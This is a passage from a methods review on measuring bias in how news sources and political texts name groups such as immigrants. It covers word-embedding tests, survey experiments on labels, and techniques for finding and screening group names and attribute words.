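2. Small classifiers, called probes, look at the average vector of a sentence. In each of the two new spaces, one probe guesses the topic or bill and another guesses the party. The probes train throughout to guess as well as they can.
3. The denotation converter adjusts its output so that the topic probe succeeds and the party probe can do no better than chance. The connotation converter does the opposite.
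4. A further network tries to rebuild the original vector from the two new ones. This stops the converters from throwing away everything except the few features that help the probes.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which for the denotation converter is

L = σ(error of the topic probe) + σ(distance between the party probe's guesses and even odds)

The function σ maps each term to the range from 0 to 1, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The full loss adds the matching expression for connotation and a rebuilding error, which is 1 minus the cosine between the rebuilt vector and the original. The second term is adversarial because it trains the converter to make a probe fail while the probe keeps improving. The probes needed four layers because a deeper probe could still recover the information that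 training against a one-layer probe was meant to remove.

Two versions had no topic or bill labels, so they kept word2vec's own task, predicting neighbouring words, as a stand-in for denotation. This meant treating anything that political party did not explain as denotation, which Webson and colleagues admit feels backward.

If the method works, names with the same denotation should move closer together in the denotation space and further apart in the connotation space. For "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens", the cosines changed as follows:

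| Training text and labels | Original cosine | Change in denotation space | Change in connotation space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, bills | 0.81 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Congress, policy topics | 0.81 | −0.09 | +0.14 |
| Congress, no topic or bill labels | 0.95 | +0.03 | −1.28 |
| Partisan news, no topic or bill labels | 0.96 | +0.01 | −0.20 |

With policy topics, both changes were in the wrong direction. The same version did well with "estate tax" and "death tax", whose cosine similarity rose by 0.08 in the denotation space and fell by 0.84 in the connotation space. A tax may be easier to handle because both names refer to a single law.

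In partisan news, 10 of 11 pairs moved as intended in each space. That count includes three denotation changes that round to zero, and no pair moved closer by more than 0.05. All 11 pairs started with cosines between 0.89 and 0.99, which left little room for improvement.

Those high starting values show why a researcher cannot tell from a cosine whether two names refer to the same thing. "Tax expenditures" and "spending programs" started at 0.99, although tax expenditures are tax breaks, not spending programs. The near-synonyms "foreign trade" and "international trade" started at 0.93. A researcher who relied on this measure would pool the first pair sooner than the second.

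Webson and colleagues also tested the vectors in a search engine for partisan news. With the original vectors, 57% of the top 100 results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. With the denotation vectors, the results were almost evenly balanced. But when they checked the top ten results by hand for ten queries, the share of relevant articles had fallen from 78% to 37%. Some of the balance may therefore come from irrelevant articles.

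The bigger limitation is that the labels identify bills rather than the groups being named. When a speech mentioned a bill, the team gave that bill's label to the speech and the three after it, so the denotation vectors record which debates a name appears in. Two names for the same people can come up in different debates, such as one on wages and one on border security, and names for different people can come up in the same debate. The team tried software that links phrases to specific people and things, but the results were too poor to use. Their method is useful for showing that party and topic can be partly separated, but not for deciding which names to pool.

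### Whether labels change attitudes

If readers react the same way to two names, a source's choice between them might be only a matter of style. Survey experiments test whether they do by randomly varying the name in a question.

Merolla and colleagues asked 2,188 Americans in 2007 about three policies, calling immigrants "illegal", "undocumented" or "unauthorized". The choice of word made no significant difference to average support for any of the policies. But opposition to legalization almost disappeared when the question described it as "the opportunity to eventually become legal citizens" instead of "amnesty", a shift of 17% of the scale.

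First-generation immigrants were an exception. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to give the most permissive answer on legal status for young immigrants when the question said "illegal" than when it said "undocumented". Merolla and colleagues think these respondents were reacting against the word "illegal". But the team looked for differences by five personal characteristics on three policies, so a few differences were likely to appear by chance. The overall null result might also be specific to its time, because few news outlets of any political leaning used "undocumented" in 2007.

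A later experiment, YouGov's *What Americans think about immigrants depends on how you ask*, used polls from December 2023 and January 2024. When asked directly, 20% of people had a favourable opinion of "illegal immigrants" and 13% of "undocumented immigrants", the reverse of what critics of the word "illegal" would expect. The margin of error was about 6.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

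YouGov also ran a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Respondents saw six groups, five of them always the same, and said only how many they viewed favourably. The average was 2.53 when the sixth group was "immigrants", 2.27 when it was "undocumented immigrants" and 2.25 when it was "illegal immigrants". So about 26 percentage points more people felt favourable towards immigrants in general than towards undocumented immigrants, but calling the same people "illegal" instead of "undocumented" made no detectable difference.

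Kurdi and colleagues used the reaction-time test on which the WEAT is modelled. US citizens strongly preferred "American" to "alien", "foreigner" and "noncitizen", and in two experiments the preference did not differ significantly between the three labels. A third experiment compared the labels directly and found "foreigner" somewhat more negative than "noncitizen", while "alien" did not differ from either. Kurdi and colleagues infer from the second experiment that the test measures feelings about the people all three labels refer to, rather than the connotations of each label. This inference doesn't apply to embeddings, which are based only on the words around each name.

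Other studies did find effects, but several of them compared names that may refer to different people:

- Pearson (2010), in *How "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" affect prejudice toward Mexican immigrants*, found more prejudice towards "illegal aliens" among students, and linked it to a greater sense of threat. But the word "workers" also tells people that the group has jobs.
- Rucker, Murphy and Quintanilla, in *The immigrant labeling effect*, ran five experiments with 2,251 people. Negative labels such as "illegal aliens" led to more prejudice and more support for punitive policies than neutral ones such as "noncitizens". Taken literally, "noncitizens" includes permanent residents.
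- Graf, Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Migrants, asylum seekers, and refugees*, surveyed 2,844 people in nine countries. Participants were happier to have "migrants" as neighbours, friends or partners than "asylum seekers" or "refugees", apparently because they expected migrants to bring more benefits. These are three overlapping groups, so the preference may be about the people.

*An Experimental Assessment of the Public's Views on Immigration* (Chenane, Pryce and Lee, 2024), the closest comparable study with a contrary result, found that "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented immigrant" produced different reactions. The Associated Press ban that Djourelova studied also had a small effect on readers' views, but after months of exposure rather than a single question. On balance, swapping names that refer to the same group seems to have little immediate effect on most people's policy views,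 and repeated exposure may have a modest effect.

None of this settles whether a source's choice of name is biased, because a writer can express contempt with a word that leaves readers' opinions unchanged. The experiments measure how words affect readers, while a WEAT score describes the text.

### Pooling names or keeping them apart

The case for pooling names is that choosing a name is part of portraying a group. If one newspaper writes "illegal alien" wherever another writes "undocumented immigrant", they portray the same people differently, and a measure that scores each name separately can miss the difference. In the earlier example of sources L and R, the whole gap of 0.072 came from the choice of name.

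Pooling names can make a difference in subject look like a difference in attitude, which is a reason to keep them apart. Suppose one newspaper reports mainly on refugees resettling in its city and another on people-smuggling at the border. Pooling "refugee" with "illegal alien" would make the second newspaper look more hostile, even if both would describe any given person in the same way.

Both arguments are right, but about different pairs of names. If two names refer to the same people, the researcher should pool them, however different they sound. If they refer to different parts of the group, pooling still fairly represents the newspaper's overall coverage, but the gap no longer shows a difference in naming. The researcher should also compare the newspapers on one part of the group at a time, such as people without legal status. Pooling loses nothing if the study also reports each name's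 score and usage share.

### An inclusion rule

A written rule keeps these decisions from depending on the results. One version is:

1. Describe the people in the group without using any of the candidate names, and settle the borderline cases, such as naturalized citizens, foreign students and people waiting for an asylum decision.
2. For each name, draw 100 uses at random from each source, with no more than one from any article. Have two readers mark whether each use refers to members of the group.
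3. Include the name if at least 90% of its uses refer to members in every source that uses it.
4. Leave the name out if no more than 10% do in any source.
5. In all other cases, sort the uses one by one and include only those that refer to members.
6. Ignore how friendly or hostile the name sounds.
7. Finish before computing any scores, and publish the percentages.

The 90% and 10% limits are judgments. In a sample of 100 uses, a share of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a result close to either limit needs a larger sample.

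Take newspapers A and B again, and define the group as people who have moved to the US from another country to live, whatever their legal status. The readers might find these invented shares:

| Name | Uses in A that refer to the group | Uses in B that refer to the group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "immigrant" | 96% | 97% | include |
| "illegal alien" | not used | 98% | include |
| "alien" on its own | 0% | 74% | sort |
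| "refugee" | 31% | 38% | sort |
| "foreigner" | 4% | 7% | leave out |

"Alien" appears in A only in film reviews and science stories, so without sorting, A's score for immigrants would include extraterrestrials. Most uses of "refugee" in both newspapers are about people in other countries. "Foreigner" usually means a tourist, an investor or a foreign official. The few uses that do refer to immigrants still count as missed references when the researcher calculates coverage.

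The researcher separates the uses of "alien" by replacing each relevant one with an artificial word, such as "alien_person", before training. A language model can make the replacements in a large corpus once the researcher has checked its choices against the readers' marks in each newspaper.

The list would change if the study covered only people living in the US without authorization. "Illegal alien" would stay on it, and "refugee" would probably come off. The researcher would have to sort the uses of "immigrant" by whom they refer to, because the word might refer to people without authorization in 30% of its uses in newspaper A and 55% in newspaper B. Without this sorting, the two newspapers' scores for "immigrant" would be based on different mixtures of people.

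## Finding the names each source uses

Researchers need a set of candidate names before they can apply an inclusion rule. They find these names by building a corpus-adapted list, which is drawn from the texts under study instead of from earlier papers. The work ranges from an afternoon of reading to training a dedicated classifier.

### Why memory is a poor guide

The obvious method is to write down every name that comes to mind. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested how well people do this. They asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, to list words that would pick out tweets about the US health law known as Obamacare from a set of 10,000 tweets containing the word "healthcare". Participants could look at a sample of the tweets.

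No two participants gave the same list of words. The median participant listed eight. The group produced 149 different words, and 66% of those appeared on only one person's list. In a second round, about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, 59% of the words appeared on only one person's list.

The team also used a sentiment dictionary to score the Boston tweets that each list matched. The public mood looked very negative with some lists and fairly positive with others. Words about the attack matched tweets expressing grief and anger, while words about community spirit matched tweets expressing solidarity.

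People omit words they know, since almost every word on the pooled list is easy to recognize as relevant. King and colleagues point to memory research in which one reminder helps people recall related words but several block the rest. Someone who has just written "immigrant", "migrant" and "alien" may therefore find it harder to think of "newcomer". People recognize words much better than they recall them, so it makes sense for a program to propose names and a person to choose among them.

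Their program works in five steps:

1. The researcher picks a reference set of documents that are certainly about the topic, and a larger, mixed search set.
2. Several classifiers learn to tell the two sets apart.
3. The classifiers then judge every document in the search set. A document that one of them mistakes for a reference document is probably about the topic too.
4. The program ranks words by how well they separate the mistaken documents from the rest of the search set.
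5. The researcher chooses useful words from the ranking, adds them to the query and starts again.

King and colleagues ran the program once on tweets about the Boston bombings, with nobody choosing words. Its top 145 words had about the same recall (the share of relevant tweets that a word finds) as the 145 words that the 43 people came up with between them, and generally much higher precision (the share of the tweets found that are relevant). The program also made mistakes, such as putting the bombers' surname, "tsarnaev", on the list of words that mark irrelevant tweets.

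A more difficult case came from China in 2012, when many social media sites blocked the names of the politician Bo Xilai and the police chief Wang Lijun. Starting from posts with Bo's initials, the program found a word that sounds like Wang's name. Starting again from that word, it found "matron", a nickname for Wang that, like the first word, no thesaurus would have listed.

The method's main drawback for finding group names is that it picks out words typical of a topic. In immigration news, the ranking would probably include "border" and "visa" as well as names for people. The method also does poorly when relevant documents are rare. Precision dropped sharply after a few words when they made up only 1% of the search set, so a researcher working with whole newspapers should first narrow the set with topic words. The published instructions end with "Repeat until satisfied", which leaves the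 researcher to decide when a list is good enough.

### Nearest neighbours of a known name

A researcher who is training an embedding for each source anyway can also use it to search for names. The researcher takes a seed name such as "immigrant", lists the 50 words with the highest cosine similarity to it, and keeps any that could refer to the group. Each new name then becomes a seed. Each source needs its own search because "alien" may be near "immigrant" in one newspaper and near "spaceship" in another.

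Most neighbours won't be names for the group. "Citizen" fits into many of the same sentences as "immigrant", so an opposite can lie as close as a synonym. Words such as "deportation" turn up because they occur in the same articles. Training with a narrow window of two or three words on each side tends to return more words of the same kind and fewer topic words, so it can be worthwhile to train a separate embedding just for the search. No cosine threshold will separate the group's names from the other neighbours, as the near-identical vectors for "tax expenditures" and "spending programs" showed.

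*Illegal Aliens or Undocumented Immigrants?*, by Hamborg, Zhukova and Gipp, gives a real example of what word vectors can find. Their prototype extracted the noun phrases from 25 articles published in 2017 about DACA, a programme that gives protection from deportation to some people who came to the US as children without authorization. It then grouped the phrases by their vectors in a ready-made word2vec embedding. One group contained "immigrants", "migrants", "illegal immigrants", "undocumented immigrants", "illegals" and "undocumented workers", along with "Latino immigrants", a narrower group, and "sympathetic group of immigrants". The list is promising, but it is only an illustration and has no accuracy figure.

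The more groups a study covers, the more neighbours there are to check. Licht and Sczepanski (2025), in *Detecting Group Mentions in Political Rhetoric*, considered expanding a dictionary of all kinds of social groups in British politics. Taking the ten nearest neighbours of each entry would have meant reviewing 1,412 words and phrases. Adding the neighbours without review found more mentions, but also so many false ones that the dictionary was no more reliable. A study of one group has far less to check. Ten seeds with 50 neighbours each give at most 500 words, many of which will be duplicates.

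Phrases are harder to handle than volume. Licht and Sczepanski found that the embedding's vocabulary lacked many multiword phrases. Joining the words of a phrase before training helps, but only if the phrase is frequent enough for the program to join.

A neighbour search is also most likely to miss the names that would change the score most, because their contexts differ most from those of the listed names. For example, if a newspaper writes "immigrant" in business stories and "illegals" in crime stories, "illegals" may not be among the neighbours of "immigrant".

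### Aligning the embeddings of two sources

Alignment looks for the word in newspaper B that fills the place "immigrant" has in newspaper A. Since each embedding has its own orientation, a program first has to rotate one to match the other. KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *We Don't Speak the Same Language*, borrowed the technique from machine translation. They collected 86.6 million comments on YouTube videos from four US news networks and treated each network's commenters as speakers of a separate language. Their procedure was:

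1. Cut the collections to the same number of words, so that the embeddings are of similar quality.
2. Train an embedding on each collection.
3. Choose anchor words that should mean the same to everyone. The team used very common words such as "the" and "of".
4. Find the rotation that brings the two sets of anchor vectors as close together as possible.
5. Rotate the vector of each common word from one collection and take the nearest word in the other as its translation.

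For the fourth step, let the rows of a matrix *X* hold the anchor vectors from the first embedding, and let the rows of *Y* hold the vectors of the same words from the second. The program looks for the matrix *W* that minimizes

‖XW − Y‖²

where *W* must be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. A standard factorization, XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, gives the answer, W = UVᵀ.

In 2020, 90.2% of the 5,000 most common words translated from CNN comments to Fox News comments as themselves. That left about 490 mismatched pairs to read. Across the years 2017 to 2020, the mismatches included:

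| CNN comments | Fox News comments | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| *liberals* | *libtards* | same group, insulting name |
| *pelosi* | *pelousy* | same person, insulting name |
| *allegations* | *accusations* | near-synonyms |
| *mueller* | *muller* | misspelling |
| *democrats* | *republicans* | opponents |
| *tapper* | *hannity* | presenters on rival networks |

The last two rows would mislead a researcher looking for names. CNN's commenters praised Democrats in much the same words as Fox's commenters praised Republicans, so the program matched the two parties. In a random sample of 100 mismatched pairs, 23 were near-synonyms and 3 were misspellings. Counting insulting names for the same person or group would raise that total, but a researcher will probably still have to reject a large share of the pairs.

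The method also needs a lot of text. When KhudaBukhsh and colleagues added One America News Network, which had far fewer comments, they cut the other collections to its size. The share of words that translated to themselves from CNN to Fox then fell from 90.2% to 61.1%. The audiences' language had not diverged that much, so most of the new mismatches must have come from poorer embeddings. With newspapers, it is safer to repeat the alignment on several resamples and keep only the pairs that recur.

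Listing the ten nearest words in newspaper B for each name known from newspaper A, and then doing the same from B to A, is a better way to find names than taking a single translation for each word. If both newspapers use "immigrant" at all, it will probably translate as itself, even if B usually writes "alien".

### Linking phrases across articles

Neighbours and alignment both compare vocabulary, so neither can identify "the group marching toward the border" as a particular group of migrants. Coreference resolution can, at least in principle, because it finds the phrases in a text that refer to the same person or thing. The cross-document version does this across several articles. It is particularly informative when the articles cover one event, because the outlets are then naming the same people and any difference in names is less likely to come from a difference in subject.

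Hamborg, Zhukova and Gipp (2019), in *Automated Identification of Media Bias by Word Choice and Labeling*, built a system to find the names each source uses and a dataset to test it on. The dataset, NewsWCL50, has 50 articles on ten political events from April 2018, with one article per event from each of HuffPost, the New York Times, USA Today, Fox News and Breitbart. Of its 8,656 annotations, 5,926 mark which person, group, country or other concept a phrase refers to. The rest mark phrases that present a concept in a particular light, for example as aggressive or trustworthy.

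The system first collects noun phrases and the links that ordinary coreference software finds within each article. It then merges them in six steps. The table gives the F1 score after each step, where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Step | Merges phrases that have | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same main noun | "Donald Trump" and "President Trump" | 33.2% |
| 2 | main nouns with similar vectors | "president" and "billionaire" | 42.6% |
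| 3 | similar pairs of adjective and noun | "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented workers" | 43.2% |
| 4 | similar compound nouns | "DACA recipients" and "DACA applicants" | 43.7% |
| 5 | similar sets of frequent words | "United States" and "U.S." | 45.7% |
| 6 | similar spelling over a longer phrase | "Deferred Action of Childhood Arrival" and "Childhood Arrivals" | 45.7% |

The best of the other techniques tested, which grouped phrases by their word2vec vectors, reached 29.8%. Ordinary coreference software reached 22.6%, with a precision of 83.6% and a recall of 13.8%. The links it made were usually right, but it missed most of the links it should have made.

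The new system had an F1 of 49.0% on references to groups of people, slightly better than its overall result. Its recall was 41.7%, so it missed more than half of those references. The system is good enough to suggest candidate names but not to measure how often a source uses each one.

In the articles about a caravan of migrants reaching the US border, the system merged "the caravan", "families", "refugees", "asylum seekers" and "unauthorized immigrants", among others. "Families" refers to the migrants in those articles but would almost never do so elsewhere, so names found this way still have to pass the inclusion rule. The scoring also allowed several clusters to count towards the same concept. The system's score might therefore drop only slightly if it put "refugees" in one cluster and "unauthorized immigrants" in another, although that would be a serious error in a study of naming.

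These results are now mainly of historical interest because steps 2 to 5 compare phrases by fixed word vectors, whereas current language models can process each phrase in the context of its article. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (Iakovlev, 2026) used a language model to find every reference to a politician or party in parliamentary debates from the UK, Hungary and Italy. The method then standardizes the references so that different ways of naming an opponent count towards the same party. In validation, the model produced no false references in any of the three countries, and in two of them it caught at least as many of the references as human coders did.

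This suggests that a current model would far outperform the 2019 system, though mentions of politicians are easier to identify than mentions of immigrants. Anyone can look up a politician's party, but a reader has to work out from the article whether "families" means immigrant families.

### Detecting every mention of a group

A researcher can also mark every phrase that refers to any social group and pick out the relevant ones afterwards. Licht and Sczepanski developed a classifier for this because dictionaries handle descriptions badly. For example, a dictionary with "the unemployed" will miss "those out of work". An earlier hand-coded study of British election manifestos had found that two parties referred to social groups in more than 2,700 distinct ways. When Licht and Sczepanski tried a specialist dictionary on hand-marked texts, it had modest precision and poor recall.

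Licht and Sczepanski asked people to mark every mention of a group in a sample of sentences, then fine-tuned a language model to predict whether each word belonged to a mention. Because the model uses the rest of the sentence, it can detect phrases that were not in its training data. They report that it stayed reliable on unfamiliar groups, and when they moved it from British manifestos to parliamentary speeches and to German manifestos. The extracted phrases showed that British parties differ in the terms they use for groups and in which groups they emphasize.

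Dolinsky, Huber and Horne (2026), in *Who Do Parties Speak To?*, trained a newer classifier of the same kind on hand-coded English and German texts, checked it in Dutch, Spanish and Danish, and applied it to 791 manifestos from eight European countries. It found 304,087 mentions, with a precision of 0.953 and a recall of 0.961. A second classifier sorted the mentions into 43 categories, with a precision of 0.863 and a recall of 0.844.

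A study of one group finds a reference only if both steps succeed. If their errors are independent, the combined recall is about 0.961 × 0.844 = 0.81, so the study would miss roughly a fifth of the references to a typical group. The first step's recall on mentions may also be lower than 0.961, because that figure probably averages in words that belong to no mention, which are easy to classify.

One of the 43 categories combines migrants with refugees, so a researcher who wants only people living in the US would have to sort its contents again. The bigger concern is that the classifier is trained on manifestos, which parties write to win people over. In these, 71.5% of the mentions were positive, and they probably contain few examples of "illegals" or of the way tabloids write about crime.

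Classifiers also differ in what they count as a mention. *HebID* (2025), a study of Hebrew political texts, notes that earlier systems find only explicit mentions, which would exclude coded names. The classifier in *Directed Social Regard* (2026) marks pronouns such as "they" as well as nouns such as "children". A researcher using it should remove the pronouns before computing coverage.

A large language model can do the same job without any training data. Jalali Farahani, Hanke and colleagues (2024), in *Who is targeted?*, gave two open models a few examples and asked them to label the social groups in political discussions on Reddit. Measured against human labels, Llama 2 scored an F1 of 0.71 and Mixtral 0.83. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so a researcher would probably get higher scores today.

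For most studies, the best of the more thorough methods is now to give a language model a definition of the group and one article at a time, and ask for the exact wording of every phrase that refers to the group. Without the articles, the model would list names used in English generally rather than those the newspaper uses.

The hand-read sample then shows how many of the references in each source the model found. If the model found 95% in one newspaper and 80% in another, the second probably uses names that the model doesn't recognize, and the passages with missed references are the ones to read first.

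### A full pipeline on Reddit

The largest recent example of keyword selection combines several of these methods. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, reduced an archive of Reddit to 527 million posts from 2007 to 2023. The posts concern race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight and skin tone. Four filters selected them:

1. The first kept posts containing any word from long lists for each topic. The lists came from thesauri and from Wikipedia's lists of slurs and slang, and the team revised them after reading samples.
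2. The second removed posts in other languages, because words such as "gay" also occur in Filipino, Spanish and French.
3. The third was a classifier for each topic, which removed other senses of a word, such as "black" as a colour. The team trained each classifier on about 1,500 posts that two people had rated.
4. The fourth removed recurring phrases that the classifiers got wrong, such as the name of the television character Walter White.

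The target was to keep irrelevant comments below 10%. In a final check, two people rated 700 comments. The share of irrelevant comments was 3.3% if only one rater had to judge a comment relevant, and 6.1% if both did. Under the stricter rule, the share ranged from 2.0% for age to 9.3% for skin tone.

This is strong evidence that the corpus contains few false hits. But like the relevance check in the study of Syrian refugees, it doesn't measure how many references the filters missed. To reduce irrelevant posts, Hemmatian and colleagues tuned their retrained classifiers to reject borderline cases, which may have increased the number of missed references.

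ISAAC doesn't cover immigrants, but its code is public and other researchers can substitute their own word lists. Each post comes with the listed words it matched. A researcher could use these matches to track the shares of different names for the same group over 17 years, as long as the names were on the list.

### An order of work

The cheapest source of names is the hand-read sample that the researcher has already used to measure coverage. It shows the names in use, including descriptions that no embedding would find, and the readers have already confirmed whom each name refers to. A sensible sequence is:

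1. List every name that the readers marked in any source.
2. Use those names as seeds for a neighbour search in each source's embedding. If the sources are large enough, align the embeddings and look up each name's ten nearest words in the other source.
3. Have a language model extract references from a few thousand articles per source. Choose the articles in the same way as for the hand-read sample.
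4. Look up every candidate in every source, whichever source it came from, and apply the inclusion rule.
5. Measure coverage again on a fresh sample of articles.

The fresh sample matters because the first one exaggerates coverage. The researcher chose some of the names precisely because they appeared in it.

The fresh sample can also show when to stop. A standard formula, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of names that turn up only once to estimate how common the unseen names are. Writers tend to repeat a name within an article, so it is better to count each name once per article:

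share of unseen names ≈ names found in only one article / all pairs of a name and an article

If a sample yields 200 such pairs and 6 names appear in only one article, names missing from the sample account for about 3% of all such pairs. This count should exclude free descriptions such as "people who crossed the border illegally", because they rarely repeat word for word and would inflate the estimate.

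A workable rule is to stop when, in every source, the estimate is below 5% and no unlisted name that passes the inclusion rule appears in more than one article of the fresh sample. Otherwise, the researcher adds the new names and draws another sample. The coverage gap still has to fall within its 10-point margin separately. Both the 5% limit and the 10-point margin are judgments.

Take newspapers A and B once more, with the group defined as people who have moved to the US from another country to live. The four names already on the list cover 82% of references in each newspaper. The search might divide up the remaining 18% like this, again with invented numbers:

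| Name | How the researcher found it | A | B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names already on the list | earlier work | 82% | 82% | keep |
| "asylum seeker" | hand-read sample | 5% | 2% | include |
| "newcomer" | language model | 4% | 0% | sort |
| "refugee" | neighbour of "migrant" | 3% | 1% | sort |
| "illegals" | neighbour of "alien" in B | 0% | 10% | include |
| descriptions and rare names | hand-read sample | 6% | 5% | leave out |

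Uses of "newcomer" need sorting by meaning because newspapers also apply the word to first-time candidates and young athletes. "Illegals" turned up only in the second round of the neighbour search, after "alien" was added as a seed.

The longer list covers 94% of references in A and 95% in B. Suppose it covers 92% and 91% in a fresh sample, which also gives estimates of 3% in A and 4% in B for unseen names and contains no new name in more than one article. The search can stop if the interval for the coverage gap also lies within 10 percentage points.

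The new names also change the result. With the four original names, B scored 0.049 lower than A. If "newcomer" scores +0.05 in A, "illegals" scores −0.11 in B, and "asylum seeker" and "refugee" score zero in both, the usage-weighted gap widens to 0.056. The shorter list had identical coverage in the two newspapers but missed a friendly name in A and a hostile one in B.

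## Adapting or replacing the attribute words

Even with a good list of group names, the attribute words can cause similar problems. A listed word may mean something different in one of the sources, or a source may express a stereotype in words missing from the list.

### Attribute words that change meaning

Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, ran the WEAT with the same lists on news, Twitter posts, biomedical papers and GAP, a small collection of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. Several words on the lists are a poor fit for some of these texts. The arts list contains "novel", which usually means "new" in a biomedical paper, and the weakness list contains "follow", which on Twitter usually means subscribing to someone's posts.

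Some of the scores seem to reflect this problem. In news, maths words were closer to male words than arts words were, with an effect size of 1.02. In one embedding of biomedical papers, the effect size was −1.40, so maths words were closer to female words than arts words were. Chaloner and Maldonado concluded that the biomedical papers had the least gender bias, but they tested only for significant bias in the expected direction. The large negative score probably means that the lists don't measure maths and the arts in biomedical papers.

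Attribute words can also be missing from a source. GAP's vocabulary lacked 39 of the 50 words for intelligence and appearance. The effect size for GAP, calculated from the remaining 11 words, was −0.64, compared with 0.98 in news.

### Learning a sentiment dictionary for each community

Pleasant and unpleasant words look safer, but their connotations vary too. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, built a separate sentiment dictionary for each of the 250 largest communities on Reddit. "Soft" came out negative in a sports community and positive in a community about women's perspectives. "Crazy" and "insane" were the other way round. Their program, SentProp, works as follows:

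1. Count which words occur within four words of each other in the community's comments, and compress the counts into a vector of 300 numbers for each word.
2. Link each word to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar words.
3. Choose ten positive and ten negative seed words that should have the same sentiment everywhere, such as "awesome" and "terrible".
4. Start from the positive seeds and walk at random from word to word, favouring strong links and sometimes jumping back to a seed. Record how often the walk reaches each word, then do the same from the negative seeds.
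5. Divide each word's positive result by the sum of its positive and negative results, and rescale the scores so that they average zero in each community.
6. Repeat the walks 50 times, each time with a random seven of the ten seeds on each side. If a word's score varies a lot, it is unreliable.

In symbols, each step of the walk updates the vector of word scores *p*:

p(new) = β × T × p(old) + (1 − β) × s

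Here *T* contains the link strengths, *s* gives each seed equal weight, and β controls how far the walk moves from the seeds.

Hamilton and colleagues checked the program against a finance dictionary that experts had compiled by hand. The program, using about 20 million words of company filings, ranked a positive word above a negative one 91.6% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the best alternative they tried. The Reddit communities had no such dictionary, so the result for "soft" is plausible but unconfirmed.

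The team also ran the program on 150 years of American English. More than 5% of the words with a clear sentiment had switched from positive to negative or the reverse, so using a modern word list is especially risky in a study of old newspapers.

This problem may affect partisan news less than the sports example suggests. The community about women's perspectives and TheRedPill, a men's community, often attacked each other, but they agreed more about which words were positive (a rank correlation of 0.58) than the women's community and the sports community did (0.41). This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that people who argue about the same subject need shared words for praise and blame.

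A learned dictionary can also cause the bias measure to count the same hostility twice. Suppose a newspaper uses "caravan" mainly in hostile stories about immigration. The program may score "caravan" as negative, and the bias measure would treat the closeness of "immigrant" to "caravan" as further evidence of hostility. Leaving out articles about the group when building the dictionary should help, though Hamilton and colleagues did not test this.

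It is more cautious to keep one attribute list for all sources and use the learned dictionaries to prune it. The researcher looks up each attribute word in every source's dictionary and drops any word that isn't clearly on the expected side in all of them.

### Finding attributes in the corpus

Pruning removes bad attribute words but does not find missing ones. Chaloner and Maldonado proposed a simple way to search for them. They grouped each embedding's vocabulary into clusters of similar words, with 3,000 clusters for the large embeddings and 100 for GAP. Within each cluster, they picked the words closest to a list of male words and the words closest to a list of female words. A cluster of food terms from Google News had "juicy steaks" and "Philly cheesesteak" on the male side and "bake brownies" and "decorate cupcakes" on the female side.

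They then ran the WEAT on the selected words. Every cluster passed with a p-value below 0.001, and the average effect sizes ranged from 1.67 to 1.89. This is not evidence of bias, because they had selected the words for the same difference that the test measures. Random numbers selected this way would also pass. The average Google News cluster has about 1,000 words, and comparing the top 20 of 1,000 random numbers with the bottom 20 gives an effect size of about 1.98, close to the food cluster's 1.97.

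The method is still useful for suggesting attributes, but the researcher has to supply the two lists of group names and the number of clusters, then separate stereotypes from harmless associations. Many of the clusters were mostly people's names.

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, had a better test, and their program needs neither attribute lists nor predefined groups:

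1. Take thousands of first names from US birth records and remove those with another common use, such as "May" and "Virginia".
2. Cluster the names by their vectors into 12 groups.
3. Cluster the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations.
4. Within each category, assign every word to the closest group of names, and keep the three words that most distinguish each group.
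5. Rotate all the word vectors at random while leaving the names in place, and select the words again. Do this 10,000 times, and keep an association only if few rotations produce one as strong.

Each rotation repeats the selection, so the test accounts for the program picking the most extreme words. A further correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

In the Google News embedding, the program found 235 associations. It associated one group of names, about 70% Hispanic, with "tortillas", "salsa" and "tequila", and also with "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported". A phrase like "illegal immigrant" can therefore be a group name in a study of immigrants and a stereotype in a study of Hispanic people. Swinger and colleagues asked crowdworkers which group of names society would stereotypically link with each of the strongest sets of words. The most popular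 answer matched the program's 72% of the time for Google News, but only 48% for a GloVe embedding.

The researcher still has to choose the names, set the numbers of groups and categories, and judge which associations matter. For example, a group of Israeli names was associated with "synagogue" and "rabbis", which mostly reflects religion. The choice of names also limits which groups can appear. An Asian-American group appeared with surnames but not with first names. Immigrants in general have no distinctive personal names, so a study of them would have to use group labels such as "immigrant" and "alien" instead.

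Another approach is to find words that two outlets use differently. In *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) trained one embedding on about 101,000 articles from the left-leaning HuffPost and another on 81,000 from the right-leaning Breitbart. They learned a linear mapping from one embedding to the other and measured how far each word landed from its counterpart. They expected biased words to land further away than neutral ones.

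To test this, they chose 87 seed words on divisive issues, including "immigrants", and picked opinionated words from the 20 nearest neighbours of each. Four student volunteers checked the choices. These words had a median cosine similarity of 0.60 between the outlets, compared with 0.56 for the whole shared vocabulary, so if anything the outlets used them more similarly. In hindsight this makes sense, since both outlets can use the same word as an insult.

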